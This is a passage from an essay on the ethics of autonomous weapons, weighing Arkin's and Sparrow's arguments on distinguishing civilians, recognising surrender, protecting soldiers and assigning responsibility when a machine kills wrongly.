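In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) divides his dispute with Arkin into two rounds, the first about telling fighters from civilians. Even software that never mistakes a pipe for a rifle can't assume that a man with a rifle is a fighter, because in parts of Afghanistan and elsewhere men carry guns as a matter of honour. A camera may also not show whether an unarmed person is taking part in the fighting. A man on a roof with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or talking to his sister. Soldiers get this wrong too, but they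 can use what they know about the village, the time of day and what happened an hour ago. Sharkey adds that programmers have no usable definition to work from, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who is not a combatant.

Recognising soldiers who are surrendering or wounded is harder still. Sparrow considers giving soldiers electronic beacons that signal surrender. These might help soldiers who have one and can switch it on, though an enemy could use one to fake surrender. They wouldn't help an unconscious soldier, who in Sparrow's example may be hard for a computer to distinguish from one lying in ambush. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones by gesturing at the camera, and pilots have then led them to Ukrainian lines. The pilot has to interpret an improvised gesture, watch what the soldier does next and accept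 some risk of a trick. Arkin doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* he lists recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges".

He has suggested that an operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in, and others have proposed that the robot ask for help with hard cases. Sparrow replies that a weapon that must contact an operator loses its speed and its resistance to jamming, which are the main military reasons for autonomy. He also thinks that recognising a hard case takes as much judgement as solving it. That claim is too strong, since people often know they are unsure without knowing the answer, and software can report low certainty. The worse danger is that the software assigns high certainty to a wrong answer, because then neither the operator nor the governor's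 second check gets a warning.

### What recent tests measure

Some of the older criticism is out of date, and tasks that were beyond machines when it was written may no longer be. In 2012, Sharkey wrote that robots might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next fifty years. Cheap computers that fit on a drone can now find people in live video. In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making the contextual judgements of war without human-level general intelligence. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can now describe a scene and reason about what is happening in it.

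The military tests, however, mostly measure how well software detects people and equipment, which is easier than telling fighters from civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made software on new military images, taken from the air and from the ground, with small and partly hidden targets. It uses two categories, "person" and "vehicle", and puts tanks in the same category as buses. Software could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing soldiers from farmers. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) compares detection in thermal, night-vision and other versions of drone pictures, using 1,700 images labelled with categories such as artillery. This kind of detection can help find guns, but it can't show whether a man beside one is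 fighting or trying to surrender.

Even software that scores well on the right task might perform worse in battle. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that developers commonly split one set of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. The test pictures then tend to show the same terrain, season and uniforms as the training pictures, so the score may be much too optimistic when the enemy wears a different uniform. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partly hidden objects among the conditions that can degrade vision software, and all of them are common in war. It adds that no finite set of test images can cover everything a camera might record.

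*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) comes closer to the real problem, though its targets are drones instead of people. Three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash) defended an area and had to decide how to treat approaching drones, some hostile and some civilian. Each model misjudged a drone at least once. Gemini classified one civilian drone as hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", which is no sign of hostility. Larger models may well do better, but a drone that has lost its radio link can run only a model that fits on its onboard computer.

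Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a weapon's software can recognise surrender. The nearest research is about rescue. *ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system meant to help medics sort casualties by urgency. *CloudTrack* (2024) used drone photographs of actors standing, sitting and lying down, and found that a person's pose often did not show whether he needed help. Researchers had to judge 3,255 figures one by one, looking for signs of pain, injury or unconsciousness. The photographs showed actors in the open rather than wounded men under trees. The stakes were also lower than for a weapon, which would kill someone the law protects if it mistook a casualty for a resting soldier. A rescue drone that makes the opposite mistake wastes a medic's time.

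### Fifty fighters among a thousand people

Suppose someone did build software that was good at telling fighters from civilians. Assume, with invented numbers, that it flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. If it scans a town where 1,000 people are in view, 50 of them fighters, it flags on average 47.5 fighters (95 per cent of 50) and 19 civilians (2 per cent of 950). So 19 of the 66.5 people it flags, or about 29 per cent, are civilians.

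Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 people are fighters. The software is as accurate as before, but it flags 9.5 fighters and 19.8 civilians, so about 68 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. This is the base-rate problem, which also arose with the search drone over four soldiers and two hundred civilians. As fighters become rarer, civilians make up a larger share of the people flagged. With K fighters among N people, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, that share is f(N − K) ÷ [f(N − K) + dK].

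Human beings face the same arithmetic. The table compares the software with two imaginary soldiers, and with the same software on a stricter setting.

| Who decides | Fighters flagged | Civilians wrongly flagged | Civilian share of those flagged, with 50 fighters | Civilian share of those flagged, with 10 fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 95% | 2% | 29% | 68% |
| Frightened soldier | 80% | 5% | 54% | 86% |
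| Careful soldier | 80% | 0.5% | 11% | 38% |
| Software, stricter setting | 70% | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |

If soldiers are like the frightened one, Arkin is right and the software would spare many civilians. If they are like the careful one, he is wrong, even though the software finds more of the fighters. Nobody has measured these rates for soldiers and software on the same scenes, so a high accuracy score for one of them can't settle the dispute.

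The bottom row shows Arkin's first reason in numbers. A robot that needn't protect itself can hold fire unless a target is very likely to be a fighter, so it flags far fewer civilians. But it also misses 15 of the 50 fighters, compared with two or three at the ordinary setting, and the fighters it misses may go on to kill the commander's own troops. A commander under pressure could loosen the setting, much as a frightened soldier fires early, but her choice would apply to every drone running the software.

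Adding a second sensor helps only if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose the weapon must pass two separate checks, each with the original error rates. If their mistakes are independent, the number of civilians flagged in the first example falls from 19 to about 0.4, while the number of fighters flagged falls only from 47.5 to about 45. But if the outline of a farmer carrying a pipe fools both the camera and the heat sensor, the second check adds almost nothing. A thousand drones with the same software will also tend to make the same mistake about the same kind of person, whereas soldiers' mistakes will vary.

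### Rage and mercy

Removing anger and fear from the decision to shoot, as Arkin wants to do, would also remove compassion. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors, whom he helped fly out. Robots with a well-made governor would not have joined the massacre, because the villagers were plainly not lawful targets. Robots whose owners had told them to treat the villagers as targets would have attacked, and neither kind of robot would have intervened as Thompson did. Arkin's design requires two people's permission to change the built-in laws of war, but this protects civilians only as long as those two people want to protect them.

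Soldiers also sometimes show mercy to people they could lawfully kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled not shooting at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A governor that checks only whether a shot is lawful and ordered would have allowed it. Arkin cites an American study of the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy. He treats this as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters. Historians have strongly questioned the figure, but if reluctance to kill is at all common, an army of robots would lack a restraint that surveys of misconduct don't measure.

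Nobody knows how many lives soldiers save through mercy or take in rage. Soldiers in Iraq admitted to abuses on a questionnaire that had no question about how often they had taken a risk to spare someone. A comparison that counts only human failures will therefore make machines look better than they are.

### How much better would they have to be?

In his second exchange with Arkin, Sparrow accepted that machines might one day tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than people do in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on artillery, where there are few civilians and the targets look distinctive. This supports Arkin's general case but gives little support to anti-personnel weapons, because the targets are submarines, aircraft and guns rather than people. Sparrow expected that autonomous weapons could not be used ethically to fight infantry or insurgents in cities in the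 foreseeable future.

Arkin has narrowed his own proposal too. In his half of a debate published in Communications of the ACM, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he recommends using such weapons alongside soldiers, in wars between states, and only for special missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Guarding the zone avoids most of the base-rate problem, since hardly any civilians are there, but not the problem of surrender, because some of the people who cross it are North Korean soldiers trying to defect. The fact that a robot need not protect itself would help most in clearing rooms, but families may be hiding in those rooms.

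Arkin and Sparrow disagree most deeply about the standard robots should meet. Arkin asks only that they do better than soldiers. Sparrow replies that when it comes to deliberately or negligently killing innocent people, the standard may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow adds that Arkin's argument would fail even if civilians consented. Villagers who say they would rather face robots than frightened nineteen-year-olds with rifles are choosing between two threats that somebody else has forced on them.

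His point about consent is sound, but the villagers' preference is still evidence about which threat is worse. We can reasonably demand that a soldier's intentions be perfect, but his results can't be, since every army that fights kills some people by mistake. If a commander is going to attack a position anyway and can choose between two lawful means, it would be perverse to pick the one she expects to kill more civilians. Sparrow's standard matters more when she uses a weapon that she knows can't recognise surrender at all. She can foresee that it will kill some people who are giving up, so those deaths aren't accidents, even if the weapon's average record in other situations is good.

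Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they prove safe and effective, and a ban if they can't reduce harm to civilians. A fair test would put soldiers and software through the same exercises, with actors surrendering, lying wounded, carrying tools and carrying rifles, and would count the wrongful shots by each. The soldiers would have to be tired and under pressure, and the software would have to face scenes its developers had never seen. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that it is technically possible for machines to comply with the law better than people do, but she worried that too few of those who build and buy weapons were investing in the controls and tests this would require.

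## Does protecting soldiers justify handing the killing to machines?

Protecting soldiers can justify handing the killing to machines only if the machines comply with the laws of war at least as well as the soldiers or piloted drones they replace, and nobody has yet shown this for weapons that attack people. Even if someone did, the argument would apply to fewer attacks than it seems to, because piloted drones already keep their pilots away from the target.

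### The principle of unnecessary risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use piloted drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft. He relies on a principle of unnecessary risk, quoted in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn 2022). Under this principle, someone who orders another person to do something good should, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. A police chief with a robot that defuses bombs as well as her officers do should therefore send the robot.

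Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. The army has a just cause, and this attack is a justified part of the fight.
2. A commander should not expose her soldiers to lethal risk if a safer means would do the job as well and as justly.
3. An autonomous weapon would do this job as well and as justly as soldiers or a piloted drone.
4. It would put fewer of her people at risk.
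5. No weightier moral reason counts against it.
6. So she should use it.

Strawser himself rejects step 5. He thinks the principled objections to autonomous weapons override the duty to protect soldiers. His principle also rules out any means that makes the world worse, so anyone who uses it to defend these weapons must first show, on other grounds, that the weapons don't make the world worse.

### Guilt and trauma

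Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, thinks Strawser gives up on this argument too early. Strawser counts only the risk of death, but soldiers also risk psychological harm and becoming morally guilty of something terrible. Riesen thinks armies should spare soldiers all three risks where they can. He concludes that once autonomous weapons obey the laws of war as reliably as the average piloted system, armies with a just cause will have strong moral reasons to use them. He argues that governments should keep developing the weapons and not ban them now, though he doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh every objection.

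To make his argument about guilt, Riesen imagines a strike that would kill three senior terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander or a panel of eleven people must decide whether to launch it, and either would wrongly approve it. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks blame, like pain, gets disproportionately worse as it concentrates in one person. If the harm rose with the square of the amount of blame, for example, one person bearing eleven units would suffer 121 units of harm, while eleven people bearing one unit each would suffer 11 in total. Autonomous weapons would likewise spread the blame for mistakes from young soldiers to designers, testers, regulators and senior officers.

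The arithmetic works only if sharing blame reduces each person's part of it. But three people who together push an occupied car off a cliff can each be fully to blame for the death. If the same is true of the panel, its members bear more guilt in total than the commander would have. Riesen also concedes that spreading responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but says it can't change how a machine behaves. It can still change how carefully people design, test and launch the machine.

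Some evidence supports Riesen's point that a pilot who is physically safe can still come to harm, though it doesn't show how often that happens. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone. Lee found that physical distance did not automatically detach the crews emotionally, and that a jet crew flying low over the enemy might be more detached than they were. Olsthoorn adds that drone warfare is "not riskless at all", because drone pilots, like other military personnel, might suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something one believes to be wrong.

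Autonomy might not prevent that harm. Somebody still has to launch the weapon, and an officer who learns that it hit a family may feel as guilty as a pilot would. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* proposes teaching moral philosophy in combat units, a cheaper remedy, so that soldiers can better live with killing that was justified. If that helped even moderately, it could prevent some of the harm without handing the killing to machines.

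### What autonomy adds to a piloted drone

An American pilot who flies a Reaper over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada runs almost no risk of dying in an attack. Making the Reaper autonomous could hardly reduce that risk, so the principle of unnecessary risk gives almost no reason to do it.

Most of the reasons Sparrow lists for autonomy are military. Satellite links carry only so much video, which limits how many long-range drones an army can fly at once, and an enemy may attack the satellites. A submarine that must stay silent to survive can't wait for instructions. Air combat can depend on decisions made within seconds. Bored, tired pilots crash drones, and software would also save on their salaries and training.

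Some of these advantages save soldiers. Pilots of small drones in Ukraine often work within a few kilometres of the front, where the enemy hunts them, and a drone that needed no pilot would let its crew launch it and leave. The argument from soldiers' safety is most persuasive when jamming grounds piloted drones altogether, because the alternative may be to send infantry across a mined field. But terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable also get around much of the jamming, and both allow a person to pick the target.

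### When both armies have them

Strawser's principle applies to good goals. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) argues that the obligation to keep soldiers out of danger seems much weaker when they are following orders toward an unjust objective. Since almost every government considers its own wars just, invaders and defenders alike will invoke the principle and buy the weapons.

A defender can reply that giving up her drones helps nobody while the invader keeps his. That is a good argument for a commander in the middle of a war, but a weak one against a treaty that would bind both armies. Unlike a helmet, an autonomous weapon protects one army's soldiers by killing the other's.

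Suppose, with invented numbers, that each army loses 100 soldiers in its own attacks and 100 in the enemy's. An army that attacks with autonomous weapons loses only 40 soldiers in those attacks but kills 180 of the enemy's. Whatever the enemy does, each commander saves 60 of her own soldiers by using the weapons, but if both use them, each army loses 220 soldiers instead of 200. If the weapons killed only 120 enemy soldiers instead of 180, each army would lose 160 and both would be better off. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Riesen, who argues against a ban, explicitly leaves arms races out of his argument.

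### Who bears the risk instead

An army can also make its soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger, which the sociologist Martin Shaw calls "risk transfer". Olsthoorn's example is NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, which killed about 500 civilians, while NATO lost no one in combat. The military ethicist Martin Cook noted that bombing from a lower altitude would have been more precise but more dangerous for the aircrews. Michael Walzer, whose 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars* shaped modern thinking on the subject, holds that soldiers must accept some added risk to spare civilians.

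Olsthoorn replies that drones can remove this trade-off. With nobody on board, an aircraft can fly low and slowly, and its pilot can look longer before firing. Insisting on a crewed aircraft would then endanger both the crew and the villagers just to prove the crew's courage. This is a convincing defence of remotely piloted drones, but the trade-off returns if an autonomous weapon recognises people less well than a pilot does.

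In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some killer robots on the ground that they would redistribute risk fairly. Fairness is a better test than Riesen's average, because a weapon that did better than pilots over trenches and worse in villages could match them overall while the villagers bore all the extra risk. Strawser's principle wouldn't permit that trade-off either, because it lets a commander protect her soldiers only so far as they can still act justly.

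### Killing without risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that complete safety would undermine a soldier's licence to kill. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* explains Walzer's view that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers who can't hurt their attackers seem to pose no such threat. Kahn concludes that without mutual risk, war must become policing, with stricter rules about force (police may not shoot a man merely for belonging to a gang) and different institutions to control it.

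Kaempf says in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that only mutual risk separates killing in war from murder. He sees American warfare moving away from mutual risk, most clearly in Kosovo.

Taken strictly, this would condemn much of ordinary war. Snipers and artillery crews have long killed people who could not shoot back, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". A threat to others can also justify killing. A police marksman may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, even if the gunman can't reach the marksman. An enemy soldier facing only a robot may likewise threaten the infantry or the town behind it.

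Kaempf looks for mutual risk across a whole war, not in each exchange of fire. His objection is therefore strongest when one side has nobody at risk. That is far from true in Ukraine, where both armies lose soldiers every day. It is much closer to true when a great power bombs a distant militia, and in that case Kahn's demand that the power arrest people where it can seems right. However, the objection applies equally to a drone that a person pilots from Nevada.

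### A permission that soldiers give only to people

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for an objection to autonomy itself. They start from the doctrine that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to attack each other and equally liable to be attacked, whichever side has the better cause. Political leaders must judge for themselves whether a war is just, because no authority above states can settle the question and enforce its answer. A soldier who wants permission to defend his own country must therefore allow enemy soldiers to defend theirs. We can think of each soldier as giving up his right not to be attacked by the enemy.

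In their view, he gives up this right only to someone who can bear duties in return, which requires understanding what a life is worth. A machine can't understand this because it has no projects of its own and no death to fear. An officer also can't pass her permission to shoot an enemy on to a machine, just as an accountant's permission to read a client's papers doesn't allow him to send them to another firm. If she leaves the choice to a machine, she wrongs even a soldier she could rightly have shot herself.

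Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is crude, it is only a tool, and the officer is the one who attacks. If it is good enough to follow the laws of war, it must understand moral reasons, so soldiers could waive their right in its favor after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the first point but reject the second, because soldiers break the rules partly by mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting too slowly. A machine could avoid such errors and outperform soldiers without understanding morality.

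That reply awkwardly implies that the objection condemns a future machine that almost never kills the wrong person but not a crude drone that attacks everything it sees, though distinction and proportionality would usually forbid using the drone. It's also unclear why better software should stop the officer from being the attacker. And if soldiers in both armies would be safer facing machines that reliably respected surrender, they might well agree to rules allowing such machines. Skerker and colleagues would answer that what matters is the capacity to grasp what killing means, including the capacity to suffer over it. Riesen counts that suffering as a harm to prevent. Skerker and colleagues don't say whether their objection should prevail when autonomous weapons would save lives.

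### If a machine can spare people, why let it kill?

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood accepts nearly everything that optimists claim for robots and uses it to argue against lethal ones. Arkin stresses that a robot can hold fire because it has no life to protect. Wood argues that if it can also move closer and aim better than any human, it can usually disable an enemy without killing him. A robot built to kill when disabling would work as well is therefore wrong, and probably illegal, since international law prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

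Wood wants robots that aim at legs, seize fighters or destroy their rifles. He borrows John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would take a soldier's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. Riesen uses the same idea to argue for autonomous weapons, so the two disagree mainly about whether such weapons should also be able to kill.

On the usual reading of the law, soldiers may kill enemy combatants without first trying to capture them. Wood answers that violence must still serve a military purpose, and that the law on designing weapons is stricter than the law on a soldier's choice of target. The practical difficulties are harder to answer, because a bullet in the thigh can cut an artery and a man with a shattered knee can still fire. Wood accepts that some of the wounded will die, but says the robot should not aim to kill them.

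Missiles and exploding drones can't aim to wound in this way. Wood would require them to get a person's permission before using lethal force, but he lets that person give blanket permission in advance for whatever force the machine judges appropriate. This allows most of what he set out to oppose, since a commander who activates an autonomous drone over a belt of trees has given almost the same permission. His argument is stronger against advocates who promise patient, accurate ground robots, because each of those improvements makes killing harder to justify.

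### The sentry on the bridge

Suppose a platoon is trying to take a bridge. A soldier sent ahead comes round a pillar and meets a sentry, who starts to raise his arms with a rifle still in one hand. Assume a 30 per cent chance that the sentry is surrendering and a 70 per cent chance that he means to fire. If the soldier waits a second to find out, a sentry who means to fire will kill him half the time, so waiting carries a 35 per cent risk of death. If he shoots at once, there is a 30 per cent risk that he kills a man who was surrendering. The law doesn't require him to wait for certainty, and few people would blame him for firing.

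If a robot goes instead, waiting carries a 35 per cent risk of losing a machine, which is plainly worth accepting to spare a man who may be surrendering. Waiting helps only if the software understands what it then sees. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) calls recognising surrender a profound and little-studied problem for autonomous weapons. If the robot recognised four surrenders out of five, the risk of killing a surrendering man would fall from 30 to 6 per cent. With a working radio link, a person could steer the same robot, order the sentry to drop the rifle and judge his response, at no greater risk to the platoon. A small exploding drone could do much less, since it can't take a prisoner or circle for long.

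If the sentry does mean to fight, Strawser's principle still favours sending a robot of some kind. Wood would want it to grab the rifle or shoot to disable. Skerker and colleagues would say that the officer wrongs the sentry if a sophisticated robot selects and kills him by itself, but not if a soldier shoots him. Kahn's paradox hardly arises, because the sentry threatens the platoon. That threat also limits how long the robot can wait, since the sentry may shout and wake the machine-gun crew at the far end of the bridge. The robot may therefore have to shoot early to protect thirty soldiers, even though its own survival doesn't matter.

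## When a machine kills wrongly, who can be held responsible?

Suppose the robot on the bridge shoots the sentry after he has dropped his rifle. The officer who sent it may be to blame, as may the people who built, tested or bought it, and their government may owe the sentry's family compensation. Philosophers and lawyers worry most about a responsibility gap, where all of these people have a good excuse. Such gaps are possible but narrower than critics often suggest, because anyone who launches a weapon she knows to be unreliable is to blame for doing so. Soldiers' honest mistakes also cause deaths that are nobody's fault, and courts seldom punish even much worse conduct.

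### Blame, guilt, compensation and explanation

People who ask who is responsible for a death may want four different things. Suppose the drone among the trees kills the man who was laying down his rifle. Someone is morally to blame if she did wrong knowingly or carelessly, without a good excuse. Someone is criminally guilty if she committed an act the law defines as a crime, usually with a particular state of mind. The state is liable if it must compensate the family because its forces broke the law. It can be liable even when no individual is guilty. Finally, the family may want an explanation of who decided what, and why their son died.

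A family can get one of these without the others. For example, a government can pay without explaining anything, and a court could convict the commander even if no engineer can say why the software fired. Most proposals for closing the gap provide only one or two of the four.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The machine has not mistaken them for fighters. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that their deaths would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

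1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes choose to kill people it should not.
3. It is unjust to blame the designers for that choice, because they could neither predict nor control it.
4. It is unjust to blame the commander, because her orders did not determine it.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
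6. Nobody else is left to blame.
7. So no army may use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends premise 1 on grounds of both respect and consequences. He thinks we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody will answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He also argues that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person.

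Designers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience can end up behaving very differently from how it was first programmed. Blaming the designers would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Armies usually answer that the commander is responsible, just as an artillery officer is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that a shell doesn't choose its target, and that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. He also argues that punishing the machine would require making it suffer in a way a grieving relative could recognise. In his view, a robot capable of that would be a moral person whom we would have to mourn like a dead soldier, so sending it to war would spare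 nobody. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom adults can't fully control but who are too immature to answer for what they do.

This argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow's machine forms and revises its own beliefs and values, whereas the drone among the trees only compares sensor readings with a profile. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the people who use them are responsible. But he also says that nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed by an anti-personnel mine. If that is a good objection to mines, it also applies to the drone, but it doesn't depend on the machine making its own choices.

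### Punishing the robot, or an officer who volunteers

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes premise 5. A robot that works among people would have to learn from their criticism, so engineers could give it "machine guilt", an internal state that records what it did wrong and how seriously, and changes its later behaviour. The robot would feel no pain, but punishing it might still make sense if the purpose of punishment is to correct wrongdoers rather than to make them suffer. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) reply to a similar proposal. They argue that correcting a robot may prevent future atrocities but leaves the original one unpunished. The families of the bombed soldiers would probably see the correction as a repair rather than a punishment.

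Champagne and Tonkens accept that the designers and the machine are not to blame, but dispute premise 4. They propose that a senior officer or political leader sign a "blank check" before anyone deploys the weapons, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They argue that punishing her would be fair because she agreed to it freely, as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for her crew when she takes command. She would also have a strong reason to insist on good testing. If nobody is willing to sign, they say, the weapons should not be deployed.

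The incentive is the best part of this proposal, but an officer's consent doesn't make her guilty. If a mother volunteers to go to prison for her son's crime, the court can lock her up, but she still didn't commit it. The bereaved would know who signed, but not why the victim was killed. An officer whose promotion depends on signing also may not be choosing freely. Champagne and Tonkens would shift responsibility to whoever coerced her, but a court might struggle to prove coercion.

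### Blaming commanders for the risk they take

A simpler objection to premise 4 is that a commander needn't control each killing to be responsible for the risk of it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's case. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, and she could foresee that a machine acting by itself might make errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone who is surrendering. Over a hundred independent launches, the chance of at least one such death is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so she can know that such a death is likely without knowing who will die.

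Other people share this responsibility. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) divides it among the weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors, because the chain of command exists partly to distribute responsibility.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman supports the same view with an American crime in Iraq. Private Steven Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and Green killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green was plainly guilty, but Schieman thinks the leaders who kept him on duty were also to blame, though they didn't intend the crimes. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on an intake form he had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". An officer who sends out a machine that can't kill discriminately would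 be at fault in the same way as Green's leaders.

But Green's leaders had ample warning, and a commander might have none. Suppose engineers tested the drone thoroughly, it did better than soldiers, and the commander used it within its limits, but it then killed a surrendering man for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If launching it was a reasonable risk, she did nothing wrong. So the objection shows that a commander is to blame for a reckless launch, but it doesn't settle who is to blame after a careful one.

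Schieman also expects sophisticated weapons to raise the standard of care by demanding more foresight and competence from commanders. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, fears that commanders will respond by using the machines as a pretext to give up their own judgement. An army that accepted "the software chose him" as an excuse would itself be creating the responsibility gap.

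### Failure rates that people accept in advance

Simpson and Müller also reject premise 4. They think commanders are responsible for killings by nearly autonomous robots in the same way that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. They also argue against premise 1. They believe that some deaths would still be nobody's fault, but that this need not rule the robots out.

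They compare robots with a bridge. An engineer builds it to withstand certain loads and weather, an inspector checks it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in three hundred years, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough for such a flood would have wasted money. Similarly, if regulators reasonably accept that one patient in a thousand will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one such case doesn't prove the company did wrong, though it may owe the patient compensation.

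Simpson and Müller want governments to set a standard for how often killer robots may attack civilians. In principle, it might allow a robot to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. In their view, a government that set no standard would be to blame for the resulting deaths, as would engineers who failed to meet the standard and commanders who used the robot outside its limits. Nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths.

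The standard must require that an army with robots pose a lower risk of wrongful death to enemy civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

A lower total number of deaths would not be enough if a minority ran much more danger. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it is unfair to a million people who run five times their old risk. Robots that lowered the risk to enemy civilians would avoid this unfairness, even if the army's own soldiers gained more.

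This is the most convincing of the replies, but weapons inspectors differ from bridge inspectors in that they work for the government that will aim the weapon, not for the foreigners it will be aimed at. Those foreigners cannot vote on the tolerance level or easily find out whether the army meets it. No government can yet show that its robots would meet it, because nobody has measured r₁ or r₂ for anti-personnel weapons.

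### Does a gap make the weapons wrong to use?

Even if there is a real responsibility gap, it might matter less than the number of people killed. Suppose that in some campaign soldiers would wrongly kill ten people, six through crimes and four through honest mistakes. Machines would wrongly kill five people, and nobody would be to blame for any of those deaths. Using machines would raise the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame from four to five, but it would halve the number of wrongful deaths. It would be strange to insist on soldiers so that somebody could stand trial for the six crimes.

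Sparrow could reply that an army shows contempt for those five people if it arranges for nobody to be held responsible for their deaths. He could add that commanders who never face punishment would grow careless, and that the machines would then kill more than five. That risk is a good reason to punish reckless launches. The charge of contempt is less persuasive if the army tested the machine honestly, used it within its limits, explained the deaths and compensated the families. Premise 1 seems too strong as an absolute rule, but it gives armies a good reason to investigate wrongful deaths, explain them and pay compensation.

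Mukerji (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, rejects Sparrow's argument but accepts its conclusion. He relies on the principle that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. Killer robots seem to lack that capability, so he would not let them decide who dies, even if an officer had agreed to take the blame. The replies to Sparrow don't refute this principle, and Sparrow later relied more on an argument from respect.

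### What a war crime requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A commander is therefore guilty if she sends an autonomous drone into a village to kill the villagers, just as if she had used a rifle, but not if she reasonably trusts a well-tested drone that then kills a farmer.

A commander who knows that her drone often confuses farmers with fighters, but sends it over a crowded field anyway, falls between these two cases. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that such crimes require direct intent, citing a 2008 decision of the court. On that reading, a commander who aimed only at fighters might escape conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter. In the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops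 shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, it held that reckless attacks on civilians also count.

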